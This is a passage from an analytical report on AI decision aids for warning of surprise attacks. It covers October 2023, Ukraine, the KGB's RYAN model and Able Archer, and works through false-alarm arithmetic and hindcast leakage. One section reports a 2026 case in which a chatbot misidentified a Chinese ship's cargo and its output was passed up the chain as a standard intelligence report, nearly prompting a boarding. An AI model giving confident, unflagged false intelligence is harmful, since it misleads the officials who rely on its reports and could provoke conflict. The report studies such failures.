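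Official evidence supports part of their case. An IDF inquiry found "a decline in deep familiarity" with the enemy's culture, religion, language and history, according to Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a ‘campaign between wars,’ Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025). At a public event in July 2026, Numa said he was shocked to find that serious people in the units had believed speech-to-text software could replace Arabic experts, Israel National News reports. His remarks are not a published finding, however, and the Turgeman committee did not mention AI in any of its six causes.

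V.'s case fits neither side perfectly. The Post's sources say she could not get a meeting with Unit 8200's top commanders in time, which would support the claim about the culture of warning. But she did reach the Gaza Division's intelligence officer, who rejected her analysis, and no public evidence indicates that he was following a model's recommendation.

AI may also have influenced the prior conception indirectly. The Jerusalem Post reports that Netanyahu and Aviv Kohavi, then chief of staff, thought the fighting of May 2021 had shown Hamas how badly AI-based warfare could hurt it. The IDF believed it had destroyed 100 kilometres of tunnels, but later learned it had destroyed 25 kilometres of a network of about 500. If commanders thought their new targeting tools had deterred Hamas, the tools would have made an invasion seem less likely without producing a forecast. The newspaper understands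 that Kohavi did not expect the deterrence to last indefinitely.

### Sensors, guns, the fence and machine learning

Many accounts blame "technology" for October 2023, but the word covers several things that went wrong in different ways.

| Technology | What went wrong | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learned analysis | It may have displaced language experts and weakened the culture of warning | Former officers and Numa's remarks |
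| Interception of communications | Unit 8200 did not monitor lower-ranking Hamas members | IDF inquiry |
| Border cameras | Observers saw the training, but officers dismissed their reports | Observers' testimony |
| Remote-controlled guns | Hamas drones attacked the towers that held them | Hamas's videos of the attack |
| Fence | The IDF trusted it too much and reduced the number of troops | IDF inquiry |

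The IDF designed the fence to handle riots and slow small raids, not to stop a large invasion, according to The Times of Israel's *Before Oct. 7, IDF probe shows, Hamas duped Israel*. Relying on it was a mistake about defence, and a perfect forecasting model would not have made the fence any stronger. The cameras worked, and the observers correctly interpreted much of what they saw.

There were technical faults too. Israel National News, citing Channel 12, reported that a Unit 8200 collection system broke down on the night of 6 October and stayed down until 5:00 a.m. Jacob Rimer, a former Israeli security official, writes in Ynetnews' *October 7 failure* that the unit's alert systems were offline in the hours before the attack and that another important system was shut for a holiday. Neither account says these systems used machine learning. Rimer thinks people misused the technology, and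 hopes language models may one day help challenge mistaken conceptions.

The best-documented machine-learned tools found targets for Israel to bomb, such as buried rocket launchers. By Kohavi's account, they raised the output from 50 new targets in Gaza a year to 100 a day. A tool that finds a launcher does not estimate whether its owner is about to invade. October 2023 is therefore evidence about what can happen to an intelligence service that reorganises itself around AI, but it did not test an AI system built to warn of an attack.

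### Where an aid might have helped Israel

A decision aid would probably have helped most by tracing the plan's history. When the IDF and V. first saw the 2022 version, they did not connect it with the earlier one. Some senior officers who reviewed it in the last year did not know that its core dated from 2018. People familiar with the Numa panel's discussions told Ynetnews that Southern Command might have asked for more troops had its commanders known that Hamas had been developing the plan for five or six years. A modern language model with access to both versions could easily match them. It is much less certain that Southern Command would have received the extra troops, or that they would have been enough.

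An aid might also have combined the signs on the last night. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given night was 0.1 per cent, and each of five signs was four times as likely before an attack as on other nights. One sign would raise the chance to 0.4 per cent, which is easy to dismiss. All five together, if independent, would raise it to about 51 per cent.

The real signs were not independent, because fear of an Israeli assassination could have produced several of them at once. If the five together were worth only two independent signs, the chance would be 1.6 per cent, still above the 1 per cent alert threshold in the earlier examples. The quiet border and other reassuring signs might have lowered it. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate what officials lost by explaining the signs one at a time.

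The IDF inquiry reached a similar conclusion qualitatively, judging that an alert would probably have gone out if a single authority had seen all the intelligence. A decision aid could have played part of that role only if it had the same access. Officers were withholding information to protect their sources, and an aid subject to the same restrictions would have had the same gaps.

Decision aids could also have made things worse. An anomaly detector that compared each October with the previous one would have classed 45 SIM cards as normal, as the human analysts did. A classifier trained on the IDF's records would have learned that the build-ups of April 2022 and April 2023 were harmless. Speech-to-text software that missed slang would have given analysts a poorer record of what Hamas members were saying. A language model asked to challenge the official view might have done no better than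 the IDF's "red teams", groups appointed to question its assumptions. The teams reported in late September 2023 and largely agreed that Hamas did not want to escalate.

### Ukraine, February 2022

Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States and Britain detected the preparations, interpreted them correctly and shared their conclusions widely. In January 2022 the British government named a Ukrainian politician whom it said Moscow was considering as a future leader in Kyiv. On 17 February, a week before the invasion, Antony Blinken, the American secretary of state, told the United Nations Security Council how he expected it to begin.

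Several European governments remained doubtful. General Thierry Burkhard, head of the French armed forces, told Le Monde that March that the Americans had been right about the attack. French intelligence had thought conquering Ukraine would have a monstrous cost and that Russia had other options. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road.

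The French were right about how much the invasion would harm Russia. But like the Americans over Cuba in 1962, they wrongly assumed that the adversary's leader saw the risks as they did. Many Europeans also remembered the false American and British claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003, which gave them a reason to distrust the source. Washington and London also misjudged the invasion, expecting Russia to take Kyiv quickly.

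Ukrainian doubts are harder to interpret. On 28 January President Volodymyr Zelensky complained to foreign journalists that talk of imminent war was causing panic and damaging the economy. He told The Washington Post in August that an open warning the previous autumn would have cost Ukraine $7 billion a month. His public calm may therefore have been partly deliberate, though many ordinary Ukrainians and some officials seem to have doubted that a full-scale invasion was coming.

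Better detection of troops would have added little. Newspapers had already published commercial satellite images of the build-up, and the sceptics mostly accepted that the troops were there. They disagreed about what Vladimir Putin intended, and a confident forecast from a company, like the one Rhombus says it made, would not have settled that. An aid might have helped with interpreting his intentions, for example by prompting French analysts to consider what Putin would have to believe to think Russia could invade without heavy losses. It could also have reinforced their scepticism, because a model asked in January 2022 to summarise expert opinion would have found many well-argued reasons why Russia would not invade.

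Detection was probably not the main obstacle in Paris or Berlin. We can only guess whether any decision aid would have changed minds there, because American officials with secret evidence and months of access had already tried.

### The Strait of Hormuz, 2026

The closure of the Strait of Hormuz during the 2026 war with Iran was a different kind of surprise, if it was a surprise at all. The United States and Israel had started the war, so the question was how Iran would respond. Iran had threatened for decades to close the strait, through which about a fifth of the world's oil normally passed, so nobody needed a model to identify that possibility.

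Critics say American leaders discounted the risk of a closure, and Brenner blames Trump's certainty that Iran's government would collapse first. The White House denies discounting the risk. Both sides could cite the same military plans, since a government can prepare for a closure that its leaders do not expect.

At least three explanations are possible. Trump's advisers may have played down the risk, he may have heard a clear warning and rejected it, or he may have decided the risk was worth taking. Only the second is disbelief in Betts's sense, and under the third the closure would be the bad outcome of a risk he knowingly took. Deciding between them requires dated briefings and notes of Trump's replies, because the public argument over who was right is weak evidence.

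The most useful aid would have traced consequences, the second of the two uses that Balakrishnan and colleagues recommend. It could have set out how long Iran might keep the strait closed under different assumptions, including that its government survived. The danger is that a compliant model would answer a question such as "What happens after the regime collapses?" without testing the assumption that mattered most, that the regime would collapse. Confidence about either effect should be low, because the public does not know which aids, if any, informed the decision.

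### Acting on a warning without believing it

The alert-threshold calculations showed that preparing for an unlikely attack can be worthwhile. The night before Hamas attacked, 671 soldiers were stationed with the Gaza Division, and commanders chose not to raise the soldiers' readiness. The IDF inquiry found that they could have done so without exposing intelligence sources. Waking those soldiers would have been sensible even if the probability of an attack was 2 per cent.

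Ukraine came closer to this in 2022. While its president was publicly calling for calm, its forces moved some aircraft and air defences shortly before the invasion, so Russia's first missiles hit a number of empty positions.

Better detection can help here even when leaders are unwilling to change their minds. If an aid reports "2 per cent tonight, up from 0.1", a commander need only agree to a precaution, which is easier than giving up a belief held for ten years. By the tests Phua proposed, moving soldiers to their posts for one night is a modest step, but calling up reservists, evacuating towns or sending a fleet is not. Leaders will want to be much surer before doing any of those, and the argument about what the adversary intends will start again.

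## False alarms: how many to expect and what they have caused

A commander who sends soldiers to their posts whenever the chance of an attack reaches 2 per cent will usually do so when no attack is coming. The frequency of these false alarms depends on how often attacks occur as well as on the aid. Suppose a state suffers one attack in 20 years, and an aid judges every week whether one is coming. The aid raises an alert before 90 per cent of attacks and in 2 per cent of the weeks when no attack is coming.

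Twenty years contain 1,040 weeks, of which 1,039 are quiet. The aid will raise about 21 false alarms (0.02 × 1,039) and, on average, 0.9 true ones. About 4 per cent of its alerts will therefore be right (0.9 / (0.9 + 20.8)). Because the aid is right in 98 per cent of all weeks, a supplier could truthfully advertise it as 98 per cent accurate.

The next table adds a lower false-alarm rate and a larger number of countries. In the last two rows, the aid assesses 50 countries every week, and one of them attacks once in the 20 years.

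| Weekly false-alarm rate | Countries watched | False alarms in 20 years | Chance that an alert is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 21 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1 | 46% |
| 2% | 50 | 1,040 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 52 | 1.7% |

Even if an aid gives a false alarm in only one quiet week in a thousand, its alerts are slightly more likely to be wrong than right. The last two rows show a problem with the proposal by Balakrishnan and colleagues to have software watch the countries that analysts neglect. At a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, the staff would get a false alarm every week.

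The alerts are still informative. Before the aid reports, the chance of an attack in a given week is about 1 in 1,040. After an alert it is about 1 in 24, and after a week without one it is about 1 in 10,000.

This calculation assumes that weeks are independent of each other, which they are not. A month-long exercise might set off four alerts in a row, so 21 false alarms could come from only five or six episodes. Similarly, an attacker who prepares for a month gives the aid several chances to detect the preparations. A quoted false-alarm rate also means little unless the supplier says how often the aid makes a judgement. An aid with a 2 per cent rate per day would raise about 146 false alarms in 20 years.

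A government can measure the false-alarm rate because quiet weeks are plentiful, but a very low rate takes a long time to confirm. An aid with a true rate of 2 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of raising no false alarms in 150 quiet weeks, so three years without one are only fair evidence that the rate is below 2 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 quiet weeks without a false alarm, or 58 years on one border. The 90 per cent catch rate is harder to check, because there is only one attack to test it on.

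### When a miss costs far more

An alert that is right 4 per cent of the time can be worth acting on. With 20.8 false alarms for every 0.9 true ones, acting on every alert is better than ignoring them all if a miss is more than about 23 times as harmful as a false alarm.

Suppose the same model has a stricter setting that raises false alarms in 0.1 per cent of quiet weeks but detects only half of attacks. The table gives the expected harm over 20 years, counting each false alarm as one unit of harm and assuming that a state which acts on a true alert avoids the extra harm of a missed attack.

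| Policy | Miss = 10 false alarms | Miss = 99 false alarms | Miss = 1,000 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the aid | 10 | 99 | 1,000 |
| Strict setting | 6 | 51 | 501 |
| Sensitive setting | 22 | 31 | 121 |
| Permanent alert | 1,039 | 1,039 | 1,039 |

The sensitive setting is better once a miss is about 49 times as harmful as a false alarm. A government that fears a catastrophic attack should therefore accept an aid whose alarms are nearly always false, and should explain this in advance to the people who will have to respond.

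This argument has a limit, because the table treats each false alarm as a fixed nuisance, such as a wasted night, when a few could be disastrous. Suppose one false alarm in 100 leads to a war as harmful as the attack the state feared. The average false alarm then does at least a hundredth of the harm of a miss, however terrible a miss would be, so the alert threshold should never fall below about 1 per cent. A milder response lowers this minimum, but an already frightened adversary may take any precaution as the start of an attack.

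### RYAN, the KGB's model of the danger

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union feared attack and had a computer model of the danger it faced. The name RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", refers to both the model and a large spying programme run by the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service. The fullest account is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The government declassified it in 2015 with many passages blacked out.

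The KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s to measure what Soviet officials called the "correlation of forces", or overall balance of power. It reportedly told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that it could not assess the balance without such a model. The model went into service in 1979 with a database of 40,000 weighted elements. These reportedly reflected the military, political and economic factors the Soviets thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves.

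The model expressed Soviet power as a single number, a percentage of American power. Its experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe from an American first strike at 60 percent, and ideally at 70. They treated 40 percent as the danger line. By 1984 the score was 45 percent. The Politburo reportedly received the results every month.

The score measured relative strength and did not estimate whether Washington was preparing to attack. The KGB's analysts instead assumed that the United States might strike if it ever gained decisive superiority. A poor year for the Soviet economy could therefore make an attack seem closer even if nothing had changed in America. The danger line of 40 was not a probability, so nobody could work out how many false alarms to expect from it, and there had been no American first strike to check it against.

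### Sending agents to look for alarming signs

The spying programme began in 1981. Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told its officers that their main task was "not to miss the real risk of the outbreak of war", according to speeches published by the National Security Archive (2018), a research institute at George Washington University. A special KGB unit asked for more time to write the requirements but had to finish in a few months, and some field officers thought the result was badly designed.

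In February 1983 the KGB sent its stations a directive with seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones. Officers were to find out how much blood the blood banks held, where government leaders would go in a war, and what church leaders were doing. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board lists further requests about the United States, including watching the movement of gold on Wall Street and of fine jewellery and rare paintings. The National Security Archive considers many of the directive's indicators very poor, but thinks others, such as activity at missile depots, might have revealed a real attack.

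A long list of weak indicators produces alarming reports even when nothing is wrong. Suppose a station checked 20 indicators every fortnight, and each had a 5 per cent chance of looking abnormal for some innocent reason. The chance that at least one looked abnormal would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. If a dozen stations did this, headquarters would receive at least one alarming report almost every fortnight.

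Officers also had a reason to send whatever they found, because the order assumed the threat was real and asked for signs of it. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later described colleagues who reported alarming information they did not believe. In a 1984 note, Markus Wolf, the head of East Germany's foreign intelligence service, wrote of "the problem of not getting deceived" by faulty indicators and asked for constant checks on whether a development really amounted to a crisis.

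KGB headquarters ordered reports because it was afraid, and could then read them as grounds for its fear. An American intelligence estimate of 1988, quoted by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, traced the programme to political concern at the top, but judged it possible that the model's results had contributed to the sense of urgency at headquarters. The American reviewers never saw the individual data elements, so it is unknown how much, if at all, a report about blood banks changed the model's score.

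### Able Archer and the response to it

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which headquarters staff rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. It came at the end of Autumn Forge, a set of manoeuvres that involved 300,000 troops, according to the Soviet military. In a February directive, the KGB had predicted that a real attack would probably come under cover of an exercise.

The Soviet Union put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. British and American intelligence also reported that the Soviets moved nuclear weapons to the units that would deliver them and stopped all flights except intelligence missions. Eight days after the exercise ended, the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, wrote in Pravda that NATO's exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from a real deployment.

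American officers noticed the alert among the Soviet air forces. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, recommended against raising American readiness in response. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board calls this "a fortuitous, if ill-informed, decision", because Perroots did not know how worried the Soviets might be. If he had advised the usual precaution of raising readiness, Soviet observers would have seen American forces preparing for war during an exercise they already suspected.

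The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought American analysts then made the opposite error. Two estimates in 1984 dismissed Soviet talk of war as propaganda and stated confidently that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict. The board thought analysts should have weighed each explanation by both its probability and the harm of wrongly rejecting it. Propaganda might reasonably have seemed the most likely explanation in 1984. But if the fear was genuine and Washington ignored it, a provocative exercise could have started a war, whereas taking propaganda too seriously would have done much less harm. Setting an alert threshold involves the same calculation, except that in this case the safer course was to do less.

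### Was there a war scare?

The board had "little doubt" that the Soviets were "genuinely worried by Able Archer", as the National Security Archive quotes it. A CIA study (1997) also judged that genuine fear was closer to the truth than propaganda.

The historian Simon Miles disagrees. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), which draws on archives in former Warsaw Pact countries, he argues that RYAN was nowhere near operational during Able Archer and that the Pact's observers followed the exercise calmly. On this account, the story that a paranoid Soviet leadership nearly started a nuclear war is a myth.

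Several documents that the National Security Archive published fit his case, although the archive rejects the idea that there was no war scare. In October 1983, a month before the exercise, the KGB's deputy chairman told Wolf that "a few assignments" had gone to some officers abroad, and spoke of still "working out a system". Viktor Yesin, who served in the Soviet missile forces, recalled going on combat alert but said the forces knew NATO was holding an exercise, though they could not completely rule out a strike. Andrian Danilevich, a senior strategist, remembered frightening moments that year but no sense of immediate threat within the General Staff. He thought the KGB might have exaggerated the tension because it understood military affairs poorly.

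Other witnesses were more worried. An adviser in the Central Committee's defence department described the early 1980s as "a pre-wartime period", and the long-serving Soviet ambassador in Washington thought Andropov, unlike other Soviet leaders, had feared an attack. Yet Andropov told East Germany's security minister that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one, and added that he might be wrong.

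Much of the disagreement is about how close the danger came. The archive finds no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent, but Miles's critics can argue that the alert raised the risk of a mistake even if the Soviets were not about to launch. The evidence suggests that some leaders and parts of the KGB were really afraid, while military staffs mostly understood that they were watching an exercise.

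The model probably played only a small part. Its reported score of 45 dates from 1984, after Able Archer, and was still above the danger line. The American reviewers found no sign that the Politburo had made plans based on the model, and said they could not tell how much it influenced the leadership. They suspected it had some influence because nearly all the top leaders had trained as engineers and would have found a scientific-looking number appealing.

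### What carries over from RYAN

Experts chose RYAN's factors and weights, and it did not learn from examples, so its failures are no evidence about how accurately a modern machine-learned model would forecast a war.

The lack of examples would still be a problem for a machine-learned model, however. The model could not learn what precedes a nuclear first strike from data on past ones, so its developers would have to train it on something else, such as conventional wars or expert judgements. They would be making the same kind of assumption as the KGB's analysts, but less openly.

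Tasking can also distort a model's warnings. If a service doubles the number of people watching blood banks, its reports of unusual activity may double even though activity at the blood banks hasn't changed. A model that counts reports will then show rising danger. Its operators can correct for this if they record how hard the service looked as well as what it found, and they can rerun the model without the reports that a recent tasking order produced. The KGB could have made similar corrections by hand, but its officers would have had to question an order from the top.

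Modern aids also work faster. RYAN's monthly results left time for people such as Wolf to object, whereas a chatbot can turn a question into a finished intelligence report within minutes.

### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated in the American military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN said on 18 September that the report was false and that an analyst had produced it with a chatbot. The story, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), relies on four unnamed people familiar with the episode.

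According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, the analyst, who worked for Special Operations Command, asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, which readers further up the chain apparently took for ordinary analysis.

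Commanders began to plan an interception. Two of the sources said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials "dug deeper into the report", CNN reported, as quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). They learned that AI had helped to generate the report and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and they called off the boarding. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

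One source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". Whether it was entirely false is hard to assess, because CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. The claim about war is a guess about how China would have reacted. A boarding would have surprised Beijing and would certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident. Phua feared this kind of escalation from fast alerts, though in this case it stopped before a boarding.

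The military has said very little. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East, did not immediately comment to AFP, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* reports that unnamed officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different orders and safety standards. There is no single standard for verifying what the tools produce. The Maritime Executive reports that CNN's sources knew of comparable errors before this one.

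These accounts omit the chatbot's name, what prompted officials to look again, and the exact wording of the question, which may have suggested the answer. It is also unclear whether the chatbot invented a fact or drew a bad inference from real ones. An invented fact is easier to catch, because a reader who opens the cited intelligence will not find it there.

Base rates alone should have prompted doubt. Suppose one cargo ship in 10,000 carries nuclear weapons components, and a chatbot flags 90 per cent of those ships and 1 per cent of the rest. A flagged ship then has less than a 1 per cent chance of carrying them. If the analyst already had good reason to suspect this ship, and the chance before the flag was 1 in 100, the flag would raise it to about 48 per cent. That would justify urgent checking, and perhaps moving forces closer, but the circulated report did not present the chance as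 roughly even.

A second look, like the one that stopped the boarding, is also the easiest way to reduce false alarms. Take the weekly aid with 21 false alarms in 20 years, and suppose that a person checks each alert against the original evidence, passing 90 per cent of the true alerts and 10 per cent of the false ones. About two false alarms remain, and 28 per cent of the alerts that pass are correct, instead of 4 per cent. However, the state now catches 81 per cent of attacks instead of 90. The gain also depends on the checker seeing the original evidence. In the ship case, someone who read only the finished report would have had nothing to check it against.

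It is partly reassuring that people caught the error in this near miss, but that is also why CNN could report on it. Nobody knows how many false reports went unnoticed and fed into decisions that attracted less scrutiny than boarding a Chinese ship. The opportunities for such errors are growing. In a January 2026 memo, the Pentagon promised to give three million civilian and military personnel access to leading AI models. If 100,000 of them each asked one intelligence question a week, and one answer in a million produced a convincing false alarm, there would be about five such alarms a year.

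### Do people stop listening?

Many officials assume that repeated false alarms make people ignore later warnings, but the historical cases are a biased sample for testing this. Elazar's loss of influence after May 1973 and the IDF's dismissal of its own warning of April 2023 seem to support the assumption. Historians study both cases because a disaster followed. A leader who took the fifth warning as seriously as the first would not appear in the literature on surprise if that warning also proved false.

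The best evidence comes from other kinds of warning, and it is mixed. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) used tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 to compare areas of the United States by the share of tornado warnings that no tornado followed. More people died where that share was higher. An increase of one standard deviation was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more expected deaths. The comparison controlled for other causes of casualties, but areas with many false alarms may also differ in ways that the data did not capture.

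Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found no such effect in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, which reports four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. The actual share of false alarms in a person's county did not predict whether they took protective action. People generally thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to say that they took shelter. The two results do not flatly contradict each other, because the surveys recorded what people said they did and Simmons and Sutter counted deaths. The surveys do suggest that the effect may be weak partly because few people keep an accurate count of false alarms.

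Dow and Cutter (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, studied residents of the Carolina coast who faced two hurricane evacuations in the summer of 1996. They found that an earlier false alarm had little influence on whether people left the second time. A stronger effect might be expected for hurricanes, because evacuating is a much greater burden than sheltering in a bathroom.

The closest study of professionals who work with automated alerts is *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), by Wickens, Rice and colleagues. It analysed 495 alerts that two aircraft were getting too close, of which 45 per cent were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored more alerts, but the study found no evidence that they ignored true ones or responded more slowly. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

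That result is encouraging, but a controller can see both aircraft on a screen and decide at once whether an alert is real, which a minister cannot do. The share of alerts that are false is also much higher in strategic warning, at 96 per cent for the weekly aid with the 2 per cent rate, compared with 45 per cent for the controllers and about 75 per cent for American tornado warnings. A minister who serves four years would see about four false alarms from that aid and would probably leave office before an attack, so any loss of trust would build up mainly among the permanent staff.

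The studies do not justify making an aid less sensitive merely because leaders might start ignoring its alerts. The sensitive setting described earlier caught 90 per cent of attacks and the strict one caught 50 per cent. Even if leaders acted on every alert from the strict setting, the sensitive one would prepare the state for more attacks as long as they acted on at least 56 per cent of its true alerts. A government could estimate how often leaders respond by recording what they do after each alert, including the false ones.

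Including a probability in each alert may help more than slightly reducing the number of false alarms. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn had people decide night after night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a decision aid that sometimes raised false alarms. Very high and very low false-alarm rates both led to worse decisions, but a slight reduction in false alarms made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing improved people's decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice. A minister who is told that the predicted event has a 4 per cent probability knows that it probably won't happen, and has less reason to lose faith in the aid when it doesn't.

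## Testing an aid on past warning failures

A government watching one border might wait 20 years for an attack on which to test its aid. It can instead run a hindcast, in which a model forecasts a past event using only the information available beforehand. The famous warning failures are among the hardest cases to use fairly, even though their public records are unusually full.

### How to run a hindcast

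Suppose an agency wants to test its aid on military build-ups. It first writes a rule for choosing cases regardless of how they ended, such as every occasion since 1960 on which a state moved at least 50,000 extra troops close to a rival's border. The rule might pick up the Egyptian build-ups of spring and October 1973, along with dozens of little-known cases.

For each case, the testers reconstruct the defender's files as they stood on each date. They date each report by when it reached the office, which can be weeks after the event it describes. In a test on Cuba in 1962, the few reports that Kent thought should have made his analysts reconsider must stay out until after 19 September. The aid should also get the hundreds of irrelevant reports, because picking out the relevant ones is a large part of the job. The people who declassified the records usually knew which ones had turned out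 to matter, so the surviving files probably contain less noise than the analysts faced. If the files include the office's own estimates, the testers should also run the aid without them to see whether it merely copies them.

The agency has to fix the alert threshold, the wording of the question and the version of the model before it sees any results. Otherwise it can always find a threshold low enough to catch every attack in the set. It also needs a warning window. Without one, an aid that raised an alert in January and never lowered it would seem to have given nine months' notice of an attack in early October. With a 60-day window, the agency would count that alert as false until August.

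The aid then works through each case a day at a time, so testers can see when its estimate rises. *FutureSim* (2026) describes a way to do this with public news. It replays 88 days from an offline collection of 7.36 million articles, releases each article only when its date arrives, and blocks access to the web.

The table scores five invented cases for a defender that needs 48 hours to mobilise, as Israel did in 1973.

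| Case | Outcome | First alert | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attack | 9 days before | Hit, in time to mobilise |
| 2 | Attack | 10 hours before | Hit, too late to mobilise |
| 3 | Attack | None | Miss |
| 4 | Exercise ended on schedule | Twelfth day | False alarm |
| 5 | Troops went home after six weeks | None | Correct silence |

The aid detected two of the three attacks but gave useful warning of only one. Its lead time for the two it detected averaged just under five days, but reporting only that average would hide both the missed attack and the late alert.

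### Crises that came to nothing

If every case in the set ended in an attack, a program that always printed "attack" would get a perfect score. Tuning an aid on such a set would push it towards the same behaviour.

Testers should report how trivial programs score on the same cases. In the seven least covered countries of Nemkova's test, a program that always answered "yes" had an F1 score of 0.403, and the regression had 0.400. But the regression caught 64 per cent of escalations and gave no warning in many of the quiet months, while the trivial program gave a warning every month. F1 combines misses and false alarms into one number, which hides this difference, so a hindcast needs to report them separately.

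Case sets drawn from memory or from history books tend to leave out crises that never escalated. Li and colleagues chose their 11 moments in the Iran war partly by asking five people in the region which events they remembered most vividly. That suited their study of how models reason as a war unfolds, but it omits the days that looked alarming and led to nothing. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that news archives have a similar bias, because journalists seldom report that something failed to happen. On one set of yes-or-no questions that researchers had written from old news, even weak classifiers got more than 80 per cent right by picking up clues that this bias left in the questions.

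The existence of a test can also give away the answer. Paleka and colleagues imagine a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who meets it in a 2025 test of settled questions can work out that the answer is no, because a yes could not have been settled until 2026, when she would have turned 100. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one published set, and at least 10 per cent in another, had answers that followed from the date of the test. A model asked about the Suez Canal on 5 October 1973 has a similar clue, because few people would write a test about a date when nothing was about to happen.

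Even a test set with plenty of quiet cases will make an aid look more reliable than it is if attacks are more common in the set than in practice. Suppose an aid catches 90 per cent of attacks and raises an alert in 10 per cent of quiet build-ups. If half the cases in the set are attacks, 90 per cent of its alerts are right. If only one build-up in 50 leads to an attack, about 16 per cent of its alerts are right.

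### The model already knows how 1973 ended

The more serious problem is leakage, where a model has information about the outcome that it is not supposed to have. Any current language model has been trained on many accounts of the Yom Kippur War, and nearly all of them explain which signs mattered.

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore any outcomes in its training data. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tried this on nine models with 477 questions from forecasting tournaments. The models had a large advantage on questions settled before their training ended. An instruction to use only knowledge from before 2023 removed 48 per cent of that advantage overall. It removed 91 per cent for business questions but only 33 per cent for politics and geopolitics, probably because models memorise those outcomes more strongly from heavy news coverage.

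Reading the model's reasoning does not solve the problem. Models trained to reason at length kept a larger advantage than the others, although nearly 99 per cent of their written reasoning did not mention later events. This weakens a method proposed in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), which splits a model's explanation into separate claims, dates each one, and estimates how much of the forecast depends on claims from after the cutoff. The method can find leaks that appear in the explanation, but a remembered outcome can also shift the probability without appearing there.

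A model can do better on older questions partly for a legitimate reason: its training data usually contains more background on events near the training cutoff than on events a year later. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, scored five leading models only on questions settled after their training had ended, so none could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older of these questions. The usual check, which compares scores before and after the cutoff, therefore cannot separate the effect of memorised answers from that of more current background information.

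### How a trace of memory can trigger an alert

Zhang and Stadie model leakage as a pull towards the true outcome. Let h be the forecast the model would make honestly, y the outcome (1 for an attack, 0 for none), and w the strength of the pull, from 0 to 1:

forecast = (1 − w) × h + w × y

If a model remembers how a past case turned out and moves its forecast a fraction w of the way towards that outcome, its error is (1 − w) times what it would have been without the memory, and its squared error is (1 − w)² times. Moving halfway therefore cuts the squared error by 75 per cent.

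The gain is largest where the honest forecast was badly wrong, as it is before a surprise attack. Suppose the honest forecast is 0.5 per cent, below the alert threshold of 1 per cent, and the attack happens.

| Pull towards the outcome (w) | Forecast | Squared error | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.990 | No |
| 0.01 | 1.5% | 0.970 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 50.3% | 0.248 | Yes |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | Yes |

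Shifting the forecast by one hundredth barely changes the squared error but turns a miss into a hit. In a quiet crisis with the same honest forecast, memory of the outcome can reduce the squared error by at most 0.000025. A leakage check based on average scores could easily overlook a shift large enough to matter to a warning staff.

Zhang and Stadie tested the formula by training two copies of an open model from Alibaba on the same text, including articles about 988 forecasting questions, but they removed the outcomes from one copy's articles. With 64 articles per question, the copy that saw the outcomes had a squared error lower by 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and by 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula predicted this pattern well but overstated the gain on the hardest questions. It also assumes that memory can only help, although a model may remember an outcome wrongly.

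Two ways have been proposed to measure leakage in a real model. Testers can look for a sudden jump in error at the model's training cutoff, or compare the model with a similar one that cannot have seen the answers. Neither helps much with the October 1973 war. The war took place decades before any current model's cutoff, so there is no jump to look for, and a comparison model would have to be trained only on text from before the war. If that model were much weaker, the comparison would also overstate the leakage.

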